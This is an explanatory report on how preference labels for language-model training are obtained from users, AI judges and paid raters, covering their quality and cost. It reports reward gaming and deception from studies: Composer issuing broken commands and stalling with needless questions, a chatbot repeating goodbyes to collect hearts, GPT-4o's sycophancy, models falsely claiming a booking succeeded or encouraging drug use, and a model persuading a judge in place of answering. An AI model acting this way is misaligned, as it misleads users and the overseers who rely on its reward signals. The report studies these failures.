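The code editor Cursor suggests code as a programmer types, and the programmer presses Tab to accept. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes training the model on these decisions, using a system that handles more than 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion zero. If $p$ is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for showing a suggestion is $0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$, so the model gets a higher reward by showing nothing when $p$ is below 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$) and saw considerably fewer unwanted ones.

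By March 2026 Cursor was using a similar approach for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company can turn users' responses into a new version of the model about every five hours, and that it tests each version before release. In a live comparison, the new model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

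Composer also learned to exploit gaps in the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so Composer began issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it asked clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because the reward didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed both problems. It argues that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, which is plausible for code, since code either works or doesn't. Still, engineers noticed the second problem by monitoring how often Composer edited code, not from the reward.

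In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Meta chatbot on the heart reactions that users could attach to its replies. Only about 0.1% of replies received a heart. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, using a million examples, 10% of which had a heart. They then combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with changes in the real rate of hearts.

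In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, giving the heart reward a small weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%. A larger weight raised it by 28%, which is only about 280 extra hearts per million replies. The helpfulness score fell by 4% with the smaller weight and 16% with the larger one. The chatbot became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. With the larger weight, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who hadn't finished talking.

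### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Both users' ratings and paid raters' choices can favour agreeable answers. The update also changed the use of memory and fresher data, and OpenAI published no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs ratings.

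The failure got through testing partly because the tests relied on the same kind of evidence as the training. OpenAI had tried the model on a small group of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their side-by-side choices and how much they used it. It had no specific test for sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users seemed to like it. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

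In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It then promised to test for sycophancy before release, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user tests look good, to give more weight to expert testers, and to try some models first with volunteers. It did not promise to stop training on thumbs ratings. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, thinks it is risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

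### When approval rewards manipulation

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with KTO on approval from simulated users. When a ticket-booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour, such as drug use, in users who would reward it for this. This happened even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, and the model behaved normally with the rest. Standard tests for sycophancy showed no change after this training.

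Safeguards only partly helped. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped falsely claiming success but began talking users out of the trip. Mixing in conventional safety data had little effect on the therapy conversations, even when it made up 75% of the training data.

The researchers instructed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment can't tell us how common such users are, but it does show why users may be easier to manipulate than paid raters. A chatbot can learn about a user from the conversation and adapt to them, whereas it usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge its answer.

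*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated. Conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a persecution story or scripting messages to a partner, received more thumbs-up than the baseline. In other conversations, some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it immediately. A thumbs-up given before the message was sent would have recorded the draft as a success. The study didn't follow individuals over time, so it can't show how often approval turns to regret.

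### Who reacts, and what they object to

The people who react are not a random sample. In Meta's data, hearts clustered in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so a model trained on them learns mostly from those uses. Wider participation seems to help, as Peng and colleagues got better reward models when the same amount of data came from ten times as many users. Their larger model, trained on 186,000 answers labelled from users' follow-up messages, was comparable overall to conventional reward models. It scored 86.0% on one standard test, where the best rival scored 95.1%, but it led by 69.7% to 62.8% on a harder test designed to catch a preference for style over substance. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) also reports gains from learning from users' conversations, particularly in meeting individual users' preferences.

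Users are a poor source of labels for a developer's safety rules, because they often complain when a chatbot correctly refuses a request. Peng and colleagues used a language model to find such complaints and correct 572 labels. With the corrections, their smaller reward model preferred the proper refusal in 90.4% of test cases, up from 28.5%. However, when the request was harmless, it preferred the helpful answer in 72.0% of cases, down from 97.0%. Meta tried filtering out similar data, but this helped little, and it relied on a separate safety reward trained on expert labels.

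User signals are most convincing when they come late enough to reflect whether an answer worked. Code that survives in a project is better evidence than a click on "accept". But the longer the wait, the harder it is to connect the outcome to a particular answer. On Meta's chatbot, users who gave hearts to a larger share of replies on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later. Han and colleagues warn, however, that training a reward model to predict such long-term use is much harder than training one to predict hearts.

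## How does a language model produce a preference label?

Users may not react to a given answer, but a developer can always ask a language model which of two responses is better. The developer then has to convert the model's output into a label, and only some methods of doing this preserve the model's confidence in its choice.

### From two responses to a probability

Lee and colleagues at Google used a procedure that keeps that record. Their judge was PaLM 2 L, a large Google model from 2023 that could follow instructions but had no special training in comparing answers. To compare two summaries of a Reddit post, they gave it a prompt with instructions, then the post and the summaries, and finally "Preferred Summary=", which is naturally continued with a 1 or a 2. The short version of the instructions was just a question about which summary was better. The detailed version included guidance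 on what to look for in coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, much like guidelines for human raters.

The judge can also reason before it answers. The researchers first end the prompt with a request for an explanation, which the judge writes. They then add the explanation and the usual ending to the original prompt, and look at the next token. The explanation is sometimes wrong. In one case the judge marked down a summary for claiming that the writer's girlfriend had graduated from college, though the summary made no such claim.

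Either way, the researchers don't need the judge to write its choice. They read the log-probabilities it assigns to "1" and "2" as the next token. Suppose the short necklace answer comes first, and the judge assigns −0.40 to "1" and −1.20 to "2" (invented numbers). The probability for the short answer is

$$P(\text{short}) = \frac{e^{-0.40}}{e^{-0.40} + e^{-1.20}} = \frac{0.670}{0.670 + 0.301} = 0.690$$

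The two tokens together have a probability of 97%. Dividing each token's probability by that sum leaves out the remaining 3%, which the judge assigned to all other tokens.

The researchers then swap the two answers and ask again, because the order of the answers often affects a judge's preference. Suppose the judge now assigns a log-probability of −0.60 to "1", the long answer, and −0.90 to "2", the short one. The probability for the short answer is $0.407/(0.549 + 0.407) = 0.426$. The final soft label is the average of the two probabilities, $(0.690 + 0.426)/2 = 0.558$.

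In this example the judge favoured whichever answer came first, so a hard label from a single order would have depended on which order the developer used. PaLM 2 L chose the same position in both orders for 18% of pairs. Averaging the two orders removes the advantage of coming first, but a strong position bias also pulls the label towards 0.5, even if the judge clearly prefers one answer. If the judge had given the short answer 0.98 in first place and 0.12 in second, the average would be 0.55, almost the same as before. Averaging the log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, and converting back would give 0.56 in the original example and 0.72 in this one.

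Lee and colleagues trained their reward model directly on the soft labels. With a label of 0.558, the loss is lowest when the short answer scores 0.23 higher than the long one. With a hard label, the loss would keep falling as the gap widened.

The wording of the prompt had modest effects. On summaries, the judge agreed with human raters on 76.1% of pairs with short instructions and 78.0% with detailed instructions plus reasoning. Solved examples in the prompt mostly didn't help. Eight of them cut agreement on summaries from 77.4% to 69.8%, although two raised agreement from 69.4% to 72.1% when judging harmfulness. Even a small gain in agreement may matter, though the evidence is a single comparison. When the researchers trained one model on labels from the 76.1% prompt and another on labels from the 78.0% prompt, people preferred the second model's summaries 59% of the time.

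### Other ways to read a judgement

| Method | What the developer reads | Does it give a soft label directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The probabilities of "1" and "2" | Yes |
| Written verdict | A statement of which response is better | No |
| Repeated verdicts | How often each response wins over many runs | Yes, a vote share from one judge |
| Expected score | An average score for each response, weighted by probability | No, it grades each response separately |
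| Trained reward model | A score for each response | Yes, if it was trained with the Bradley-Terry model |
| Density ratio | How much more probable a stronger model makes each response than a weaker one does | No, the difference has no fixed scale |

According to Lambert, developers used to compare the probabilities of two answer tokens, but as models have improved, they more often have the judge explain its reasoning and then pick a winner. Reading token probabilities after the reasoning may add little, because a judge that has just written that summary 2 is better will almost certainly answer 2.

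A developer can still get a soft label from written verdicts by running the judge many times and counting the verdicts. Lee and colleagues tried a similar method, averaging the probabilities that followed 16 different explanations. Agreement with human raters fell from 78.0% with a single explanation, written at temperature 0, to 76.2% at temperature 0.3 and 72.8% at temperature 1.0. Four explanations did about as well as 16, so the number of samples didn't cause the drop. The researchers suspect that higher temperatures produced worse explanations, and in one of their examples the judge attributed a detail to the wrong summary. Lambert cites other studies in which repeated sampling improved judgements, so the result may not apply to newer judges.

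Instead of comparing two responses, a judge can score one at a time. Lee and colleagues asked for a score from 1 to 10, read the probability of each possible score, and calculated the average:

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i)$$

Suppose the judge assigns the short necklace answer probabilities of 0.2 for a 7, 0.5 for an 8 and 0.3 for a 9, which gives an expected score of 8.1. Suppose the long answer gets 0.1 for a 6, 0.4 for a 7 and 0.5 for an 8, which gives an expected score of 7.4. If the judge wrote only the most probable score, both answers would get an 8 and the difference between them would be lost. But the 0.7-point difference isn't a probability, and the developer would need another rule to convert it into one.

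Scores like these can replace preference labels. In direct RLAIF, as Lee and colleagues call it, the judge scores each new response during reinforcement learning, and the score, rescaled to between −1 and 1, is the reward. This avoids a weakness of reward models, which learn from responses that the language model wrote before training and become less reliable as its writing changes. The drawback is that the judge has to run throughout training, instead of once to label a dataset.

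A reward model can also label new pairs. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), the researchers sampled two answers to each prompt from the model they were training and had PairRM, a small model trained on preferences, choose between them. They also relabelled an older dataset with PairRM so that a change of labeller wouldn't distort their comparison between old and new responses. With a Bradley-Terry reward model, the logistic function of the difference between the two answers' scores gives a soft label directly. But training such a model first requires preference labels.

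### Comparing a stronger model with a weaker one

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Dr. SoW*, label pairs without asking any model for an opinion. They take two models from the same family, one better aligned with human preferences than the other, and calculate

$$\log \pi_S(y \mid x) - \log \pi_W(y \mid x)$$

for each response $y$ to the prompt $x$, where $\pi_S$ and $\pi_W$ are its probabilities under the stronger and the weaker model. The response with the higher value becomes the preferred one. Suppose the stronger model gives the short necklace answer a log-probability of −40 and the long one −270, while the weaker model gives them −46 and −273. The difference is 6 for the short answer and 3 for the long one, so the short one wins. Looking only at the stronger model would favour almost any short answer over a long one. Subtracting the weaker model's figure removes much of that effect.

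The formula resembles the DPO loss, which also compares a model with a reference version of itself. But Xu and colleagues found that the models before and after DPO weren't the best pair to use. Across 221 pairs, labels were more accurate when the gap in quality between the two models was larger, and close to random when there was no gap. Xu and colleagues recommend using a weaker model that has had no preference training as the reference.

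Their main pair of 7-billion-parameter models scored 77.2% on RewardBench, a test made of pairs of responses with a human-verified winner. Adding instructions for the type of question, such as safety or mathematics, raised this to 82.6%, close to the 85.2% that GPT-4 Turbo scored as an ordinary judge. The stronger model of the pair scored 50.0% when prompted as an ordinary judge, the same as guessing. A small model's probabilities can therefore contain a good deal of information about preferences even when the model is useless at stating them.

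This method still needs preference data, because the stronger model had been trained with DPO. When neither model had any preference training, labels from the basic formula barely improved the model that learned from them. Labels from the better pair, with instructions added, raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's length-corrected win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 chat test from 22.9% to 40.7%. Labels from a leading reward model raised it to 55.2%, but on Arena-Hard, a test with harder questions, they led to a score of 30.6%, against 37.4% with the better pair's labels.

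### Human and AI labels in the same experiment

Lee and colleagues also tested whether their judge's labels could replace human ones. They took datasets that people had already labelled, had the judge label the same kinds of pairs, and trained a reward model on each set of labels. They then used each reward model to train a small version of PaLM 2 with reinforcement learning. People compared the trained models' responses with those of a baseline, the same model before reinforcement learning.

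On summaries, evaluators preferred the model trained on AI labels to the baseline 71% of the time, and the model trained on human labels 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and when evaluators compared the two trained models directly, they split about evenly. AI labels did better on harmless dialogue, where evaluators judged 88% of responses harmless, compared with 76% after training on human labels and 64% for the baseline.

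Part of the gain on summaries came from length. Both trained models wrote longer summaries than the baseline, and after a statistical correction for length their win rates fell to 59% and 61%. The two kinds of label were still about equal, and AI labels still did better on harmlessness. Lee and colleagues also tried the Reddit votes in the Stanford dataset, but after the same correction neither human nor AI labels gave a meaningful improvement.

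Direct scoring did at least as well as training a reward model on the judge's labels. With the smallest PaLM 2 model as judge, evaluators preferred summaries from the model trained with direct scoring to the baseline's 74% of the time, compared with 68% when the same judge's labels were used to train a reward model. For helpful dialogue, they preferred the direct-scoring model's responses to the baseline's 66% of the time, even though the judge was identical to the model at the start of training.

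These are early results from a small model on fairly short texts. A judge can check a summary against the post, but many questions people now ask chatbots have no source text to check the answer against. The models may also have learned different things from the two kinds of labels, even though their average win rates were equal. The researchers noticed that the model trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details, while the one trained on AI labels sometimes wrote run-on sentences. A small follow-up found no significant difference in quality.

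### Judges that reason at length

Newer judges can write hundreds of tokens of reasoning before they decide. Studies in 2025 found that this improves their accuracy on standard tests, but a judge that does well on a fixed test may still fail when a model is trained against it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Meta and Yale tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They treated the judgements of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as correct and trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate it, some with reasoning and some without.

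On pairwise comparisons, an 8-billion-parameter judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b 79.8% of the time without reasoning and 85.0% with it. After training, the figures were 90.0% and 94.8%. For judges that scored single responses, increasing the reasoning from about 43 tokens to about 980 raised agreement with gpt-oss-120b from 79.9 to 89.3, on a scale where 100 is perfect.

The gap became much wider when the judges supplied the reward in reinforcement learning, using expected scores from 0 to 9. Models trained against judges without reasoning eventually got nearly perfect scores from those judges, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall, and giving a judge a rubric for each prompt didn't prevent it. Models trained against reasoning judges kept getting higher scores from gpt-oss-120b, but only when the judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's own reasoning.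 Judges that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone failed in the same way as judges without reasoning.

But when the researchers read the high-scoring responses, they found that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had learned to deceive the judge with text meant to persuade it that the response was appropriate, instead of answering the question. The responses also deceived a different judge, GPT-4.1, on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, where the Llama model scored 89.6% and ranked above several leading models of 2025. Rewriting the judge's instructions to warn against this trick didn't prevent the deception.

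The experiment shows that reasoning makes a judge a better copy of gpt-oss-120b, including its weaknesses. It is weaker evidence of whether people would prefer the resulting models, and the fake answers suggest they wouldn't. Labelling a fixed dataset may be safer than scoring responses throughout training, because the model can't keep adjusting its answers to what the judge rewards, but Liu and colleagues didn't test this. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while labels from models have little noise but more bias. During training, a model can learn to exploit a consistent bias but not random errors.

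### How open models use judges

The UltraFeedback dataset made judge labels common in open models. To build it, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 prompts and had four models drawn at random from a pool of 17 answer each one. GPT-4 then saw the four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Its instructions defined each score and required it to give reasons. This produced about 256,000 scored answers and 340,000 preference pairs.

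A simplified version of UltraFeedback for preference training keeps one pair of answers per prompt. The answer with the highest overall score becomes the chosen response, and one of the other three, picked at random, becomes the rejected one. The hard label omits the scores, so a pair with averages of 4.75 and 4.5 gets the same label as a pair with averages of 4.75 and 1.5.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared several preference datasets and found that UltraFeedback was the best. The results also suggested that GPT-4's choices mattered more than the strength of the models that wrote the answers. Developers of the open models Zephyr, Tulu 3 and Olmo 2 used judge-labelled data of this kind, and the dataset for the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 covers 272,000 prompts.

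*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), a recent version of the procedure, scores answers separately instead of four at a time. It collects answers from 30 models and uses a judge to score them on the same four qualities. The answer with the higher average wins, so the final label is again hard. The main change is how the system chooses pairs to label. A small reward model predicts the quality of every answer and how uncertain each prediction is, and the system picks pairs whose answers are likely to differ a lot in quality. Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs did better on average than models trained on 60,000 pairs chosen at random or by UltraFeedback's method. Much of the gain came from AlpacaEval 2, which itself uses a model as judge. The method also needs many more answers than it labels, so it reduces the amount of judging but not the number of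 answers that models must write.

Some developers now label pairs without a judge. They have a large and a small model from the same family answer each prompt, and label the large model's answer as preferred. The idea is that the gap in quality between the two answers matters more than how good either one is. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), this rule agreed with GPT-4o's labels on 80.5% of pairs, and models trained on its labels did about as well as models trained on GPT-4o's, except on AlpacaEval 2. The developers of SmolLM3 used the rule, and *Olmo 3* (2025) describes building DPO pairs from models with a clear gap in ability.

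The danger is that a model learns the large model's habits instead of its strengths. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well a single feature of style predicts the label:

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_{\text{large}} - p_{\text{small}}|$$

Here $p_{\text{large}}$ and $p_{\text{small}}$ are the fractions of the large and small models' answers that have the feature. If the large model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the small one in 30%, a rule that always prefers bullet points gets 75% of the labels right without considering quality. More data from the same two models won't remove this shortcut.

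In Curci and colleagues' experiments, DPO on the original judge-labelled dataset, with answers from many models, raised a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model's average score on four tests by 4.80 points. With answers from just two models and no judge, the average fell by 0.14 points. Melikidze and colleagues had found the opposite for DPO on an 8-billion-parameter model, where the size rule beat UltraFeedback's original labels, though reward models trained with the size rule did much worse. The two studies used different prompts and trained different models, and it isn't clear which difference matters. Curci and colleagues' comparison also changed both the labeller and the variety of the answers. For most of the models they tested, using answers from more models recovered some of the loss without a judge, so the judge doesn't account for all of the 4.80 points.

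## What does a label cost from a person and from a model?

The price of a label can include writing the prompt, generating the responses, comparing them and checking the result, plus set-up work such as recruiting raters or testing an automated judge's instructions. Published prices rarely cover all of this, so two prices for "a label" may include quite different work.

*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually complete account of what labels from a model cost. The researchers had a small model write conversations that each ended in two alternative replies, and a larger model judge which reply was better. For a dataset of about 105,000 pairs, writing the prompts and replies cost $15.56 at commercial prices, including the roughly half of the conversations that were later discarded. Judging cost $1,052.67, nearly 99% of the total, because the judge compared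 each pair 32 times and wrote almost 400 tokens each time. The total excludes the researchers' work on instructions and on rules for removing repetitive conversations.

Most of the cost of human labels is the raters' time, and quality control multiplies that cost. NVIDIA, for instance, pays three to five raters to label each pair, including pairs it later drops.

### The 2023 estimate, line by line

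Lee and colleagues estimated the cost of labeling one pair of Reddit summaries. For human labels, they used the rates of Google Cloud's annotation service, which charged $90 to $129 per 1,000 50-word units. The midpoint is about $0.11 per unit. A post and its two summaries averaged 304 words, or 6.08 units, so a human label would cost about $0.67.

They based the cost of a model's label on the price of GPT-4, although their own judge was PaLM 2. GPT-4 then cost $30 per million tokens read and $60 per million written. The last column below repeats the calculation for Qwen-3-32B, the open model that Banerjee and colleagues used as a judge. The provider Groq charged $0.29 per million tokens read and $0.59 per million written for that model in July 2026.

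| Item | Tokens | GPT-4, 2023 | Qwen-3-32B, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the instructions, post and summaries | 830 | $0.0249 | $0.00024 |
| Writing an explanation | 61 | $0.0037 | $0.00004 |
| One comparison | 891 | $0.0286 | $0.00028 |
| Two comparisons, one in each order | 1,782 | $0.0571 | $0.00055 |

In 2023, a preference label from a person cost about 12 times as much as one from GPT-4. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate leaves out rater training, the higher price of experts and the work of setting up the judge. It also excludes the cost of a second rater and of the posts and summaries, which already existed. The GPT-4 figure is low too, because the judge processes everything again after writing its explanation. Including that second pass would have raised the figure to about $0.11.

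The 2026 price is about a hundred times lower, but the two judges may not be equally accurate on these summaries, and newer judges produce longer outputs. Banerjee and colleagues' judge averaged about 680 tokens per comparison on summaries, compared with 61 in the estimate. At 680 tokens each, two comparisons would cost $0.0013.

Another way to update the figure is to apply a general rate of decline. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. Three years at that rate would reduce $0.057 to less than $0.00003. But the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years after a model first reaches the score, and three years at that rate would give $0.00055, the same as the Qwen figure.

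That match is partly luck, because Roodman and Bye measured performance in maths, science and games such as chess, not in judging text. They also warn against reading their numbers as exact. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates ranging from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. A developer can better estimate what a label costs today by multiplying token counts by current prices.

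### What raters earn

The price of a human label depends on hourly pay and how long the judgement takes. A two-minute judgement at $20 an hour costs $0.67, the same as the Google Cloud estimate.

Quick judgements are cheap even from people. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) paid crowd workers £9 an hour to decide whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. Labelling 5,000 comments cost $416, or $0.083 each, and a quarter of that was the platform's fee. GPT-5.2 labelled comments for about $0.001 each. The workers' wages covered only about 12 seconds per judgement, and the median comment in the collection was 14 words long. Comparing two long answers takes much more than 12 seconds, so $0.083 is close to a lower limit for a preference label from a paid rater in a rich country.

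Most data labellers live in low-wage countries, according to an investigation reported by AFP (2025). Pay is higher in America and Europe and rises steeply with expertise. Outlier, a subsidiary of Scale AI, was listing work for experts in biology, Malay and Spanish-language coding at $30 to $50 an hour. Another company, Alignerr, pays generalists $20 to $40 an hour and people with credentials such as a doctorate in chemistry up to $200, according to the careers site Built In. By October 2026 recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys (PYMNTS, 2026).

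Raters can earn well below the advertised rate. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a man on $15 an hour who did 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training in his first three months, so he earned $11.25 an hour overall. A former worker wrote in The Spinoff that the rate fell in steps to $25 an hour for a set number of minutes on each task, and about $14 an hour after that. These individual accounts don't show what is typical, but they suggest that suppliers sometimes shift the cost of training onto raters.

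An expert's label can cost far more than a crowd worker's. The lawyers who compared legal memos took a median of 1.92 minutes per comparison, which comes to $12.80 at $400 an hour. Mercor, which recruits professionals to train and evaluate models, pays its contractors about two-thirds of its revenue. At that ratio, a client would pay roughly $19 for one lawyer's comparison and $58 for three. At that price, a developer can't afford to have experts label pairs that a cheaper rater could handle.

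Low bids can lead to poor data. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), a report on the Chinese data industry, describes an order worth 5 million yuan that passed through layers of subcontractors until the rate was 1.5 to 3 yuan per item, or about $0.22 to $0.44. The first 5% of the data was carefully labelled and the rest was padding. Buyers have responded by training models with and without each supplier's data and blacklisting suppliers whose data doesn't help. These tests can catch errors that reviewers miss, but the price per label doesn't include the cost of the training runs.

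### What laboratories spend

Laboratories don't publish what they spend on preference labels, but suppliers' revenue gives some idea of the wider market. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, and about 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models. The Information saw these figures in a financial document, according to 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each.

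Surge AI, like Mercor, is a large supplier, with revenue of about $1.2 billion in 2024 according to a Forbes figure cited by Huxiu. Forbes also estimated that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026).

Laboratories are spending billions of dollars a year on human work, while a model can compare two short texts for a fraction of a cent. Only part of that money goes to preference labels. The suppliers also sell evaluations of finished models, example answers and simulated environments in which AI agents can practise tasks, and none of these reports separates the categories.

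### The same budget for people and models

Which labels a developer should buy depends on their quality as well as their price, since one good label might improve a model more than a hundred poor ones. Banerjee and colleagues compared human and model labels bought with equal budgets, whereas earlier comparisons, including that of Lee and colleagues, used equal numbers of labels.

They trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. A base model is trained to continue text but not to act as an assistant. The two tasks were helpful conversation and summarising Reddit posts, and the budgets were $100, $200, $300, $400 and $1,000. At $1.30 per human pair, $1,000 buys 769 pairs. A synthetic pair cost $0.0102 for conversation and $0.0194 for summaries, so $1,000 buys about 98,000 or 52,000 pairs. Because a few hundred human pairs are too few to train on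 properly, they added a $13,000 budget for human data, enough for 10,000 pairs.

The human data for conversation came from NVIDIA's HelpSteer3, Anthropic's 2022 comparisons and the Stanford dataset of Reddit votes, and the human data for summaries came from comparisons OpenAI had collected. To make the synthetic conversations, the researchers gave an 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3 a persona, had it write both the user's messages and the assistant's, and sampled two versions of the last reply. Qwen-3-32B then compared the two versions 32 times, in random order, and the majority verdict became a single hard label.

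The researchers first trained each base model to imitate the chosen responses, then trained it on the pairs with DPO. They ran every combination twice with different samples. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, then compared the trained model's responses to 2,048 test prompts with the responses that human raters had preferred in the original datasets. The win rate is how often gpt-oss-20b favoured the trained model's response.

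Synthetic data matched or beat human data at every budget that both sources shared. In conversation, most of the improvement came within the first few hundred dollars. After that, Llama and Qwen levelled off, while Olmo's win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at $1,000. The share of Olmo's replies that broke off mid-sentence also rose, from 5.5% to 17.5%.

Banerjee and colleagues suspect that the plateau comes from the quality of the data. One small model wrote every conversation and one judge labelled every pair, so later examples probably repeat much of what is in earlier ones. Another likely reason is that base models learn easy things first, such as answering in the assistant's voice and stopping when the answer is complete. Even $100 buys almost 10,000 synthetic conversations, which may be enough to learn these.

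Models trained on human data improved more slowly as the budget grew, but they kept improving. Up to $1,000, models trained on HelpSteer3 stayed close to their untrained win rates. At $13,000, Llama and Qwen beat their best results with synthetic data, but Olmo did not. Banerjee and colleagues describe the gap in budgets as roughly two orders of magnitude, but they tried no HelpSteer3 budget between $1,000 and $13,000, so human data may have caught up well before $13,000. Llama and Qwen also did better with 10,000 human pairs than with any number of synthetic pairs up to 98,000, so for these two models human data was more useful per pair and its only disadvantage was price.

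On summaries, human data never did as well as synthetic data. Llama's best win rate was 59% with human data and 72% with synthetic data. Qwen could already summarise fairly well, and small amounts of human data made it worse. Its win rate fell from 41% before training to 20% with 230 human pairs, recovered at about 6,000 pairs, and reached only 53% with 12,000 pairs, which cost $15,600. Synthetic data costing a few hundred dollars gave Qwen a higher win rate.

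### The forum-vote dataset

Training on the Reddit votes gave the worst results. All three models had lower win rates afterward than before, and more data didn't help. The researchers had used only four question-and-answer forums, taken one pair of comments per post and required the winning comment to have more than twice the loser's score, which should have removed many of the weakest labels.

They blame the votes, which reflect a comment's visibility and humour as well as its helpfulness. They may be right, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the votes from that of the comments, because every model was first trained to imitate the winning comments, and a good forum comment isn't written like a chatbot's reply. The earlier finding that a model can predict the winning comment in 72–73% of pairs suggests that the votes contain usable information. Training a reward model on the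 votes, without teaching the language model to write like a Reddit user, would test the labels more fairly. Lee and colleagues did train reward models on this dataset and got no meaningful improvement after correcting for length, so the votes may well be part of the problem too.

Banerjee and colleagues assigned each Reddit pair a cost of $1.30, but nobody paid that price because the voters worked for free. For a developer with access to the votes, the data would have been almost free, but it would still have made the models worse.

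### How much depends on the price, the judge and the generator

Banerjee and colleagues took the $1.30 figure not from any of the datasets in their study but from a 2022 Anthropic project in which crowd workers tried to provoke a model into harmful replies. That project paid crowd workers at least $60,000 for between 39,000 and 45,000 samples, or $1.33 to $1.54 each. The researchers redrew their results with prices from $1.00 to $1.60 and found the same pattern, but the true price of HelpSteer3 could be far outside that range because several raters judged each pair and wrote out their reasons. If three people spent five minutes each at $20 an hour, a pair would cost $5 and the largest human budget would be $50,000 instead of $13,000.

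A higher human price only strengthens the case for synthetic data. To fit 10,000 human pairs into the $1,000 budget, a developer would have to get them for $0.10 each, barely more than the price of classifying a short TikTok comment. So the conclusion that synthetic data is the better buy on a small budget doesn't depend much on the borrowed price. However, the budgets leave out the cost of training, and for conversation, $1,000 buys more than a hundred times as many synthetic pairs to train on as human pairs.

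Using a model to judge the results is a more serious concern. One model chose the synthetic labels and another scored the outcome, and the two may share preferences that people don't have. To check this, two of the researchers judged 50 comparisons for each task themselves. On conversation, they agreed with each other 80% of the time, while one agreed with the judge 72% of the time and the other 76%. On summaries, they agreed with each other only 60% of the time, less often than either agreed with the judge. Fifty comparisons per task are too few to rule out a moderate bias towards models trained on synthetic data.

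The result for summaries is open to doubt because the judge's instructions treated conciseness and correct format as conditions that a summary had to meet before its coverage or accuracy counted. Models trained on synthetic data wrote summaries of 92 tokens on average, while those trained on human data wrote 213. Banerjee and colleagues argue that the shorter outputs make it unlikely that length explains the advantage of synthetic data. That argument works for a judge that favours long answers, but this one was instructed to favour short ones. Human evaluators might still prefer the summaries from models trained on synthetic data, but this was not tested on a large scale.

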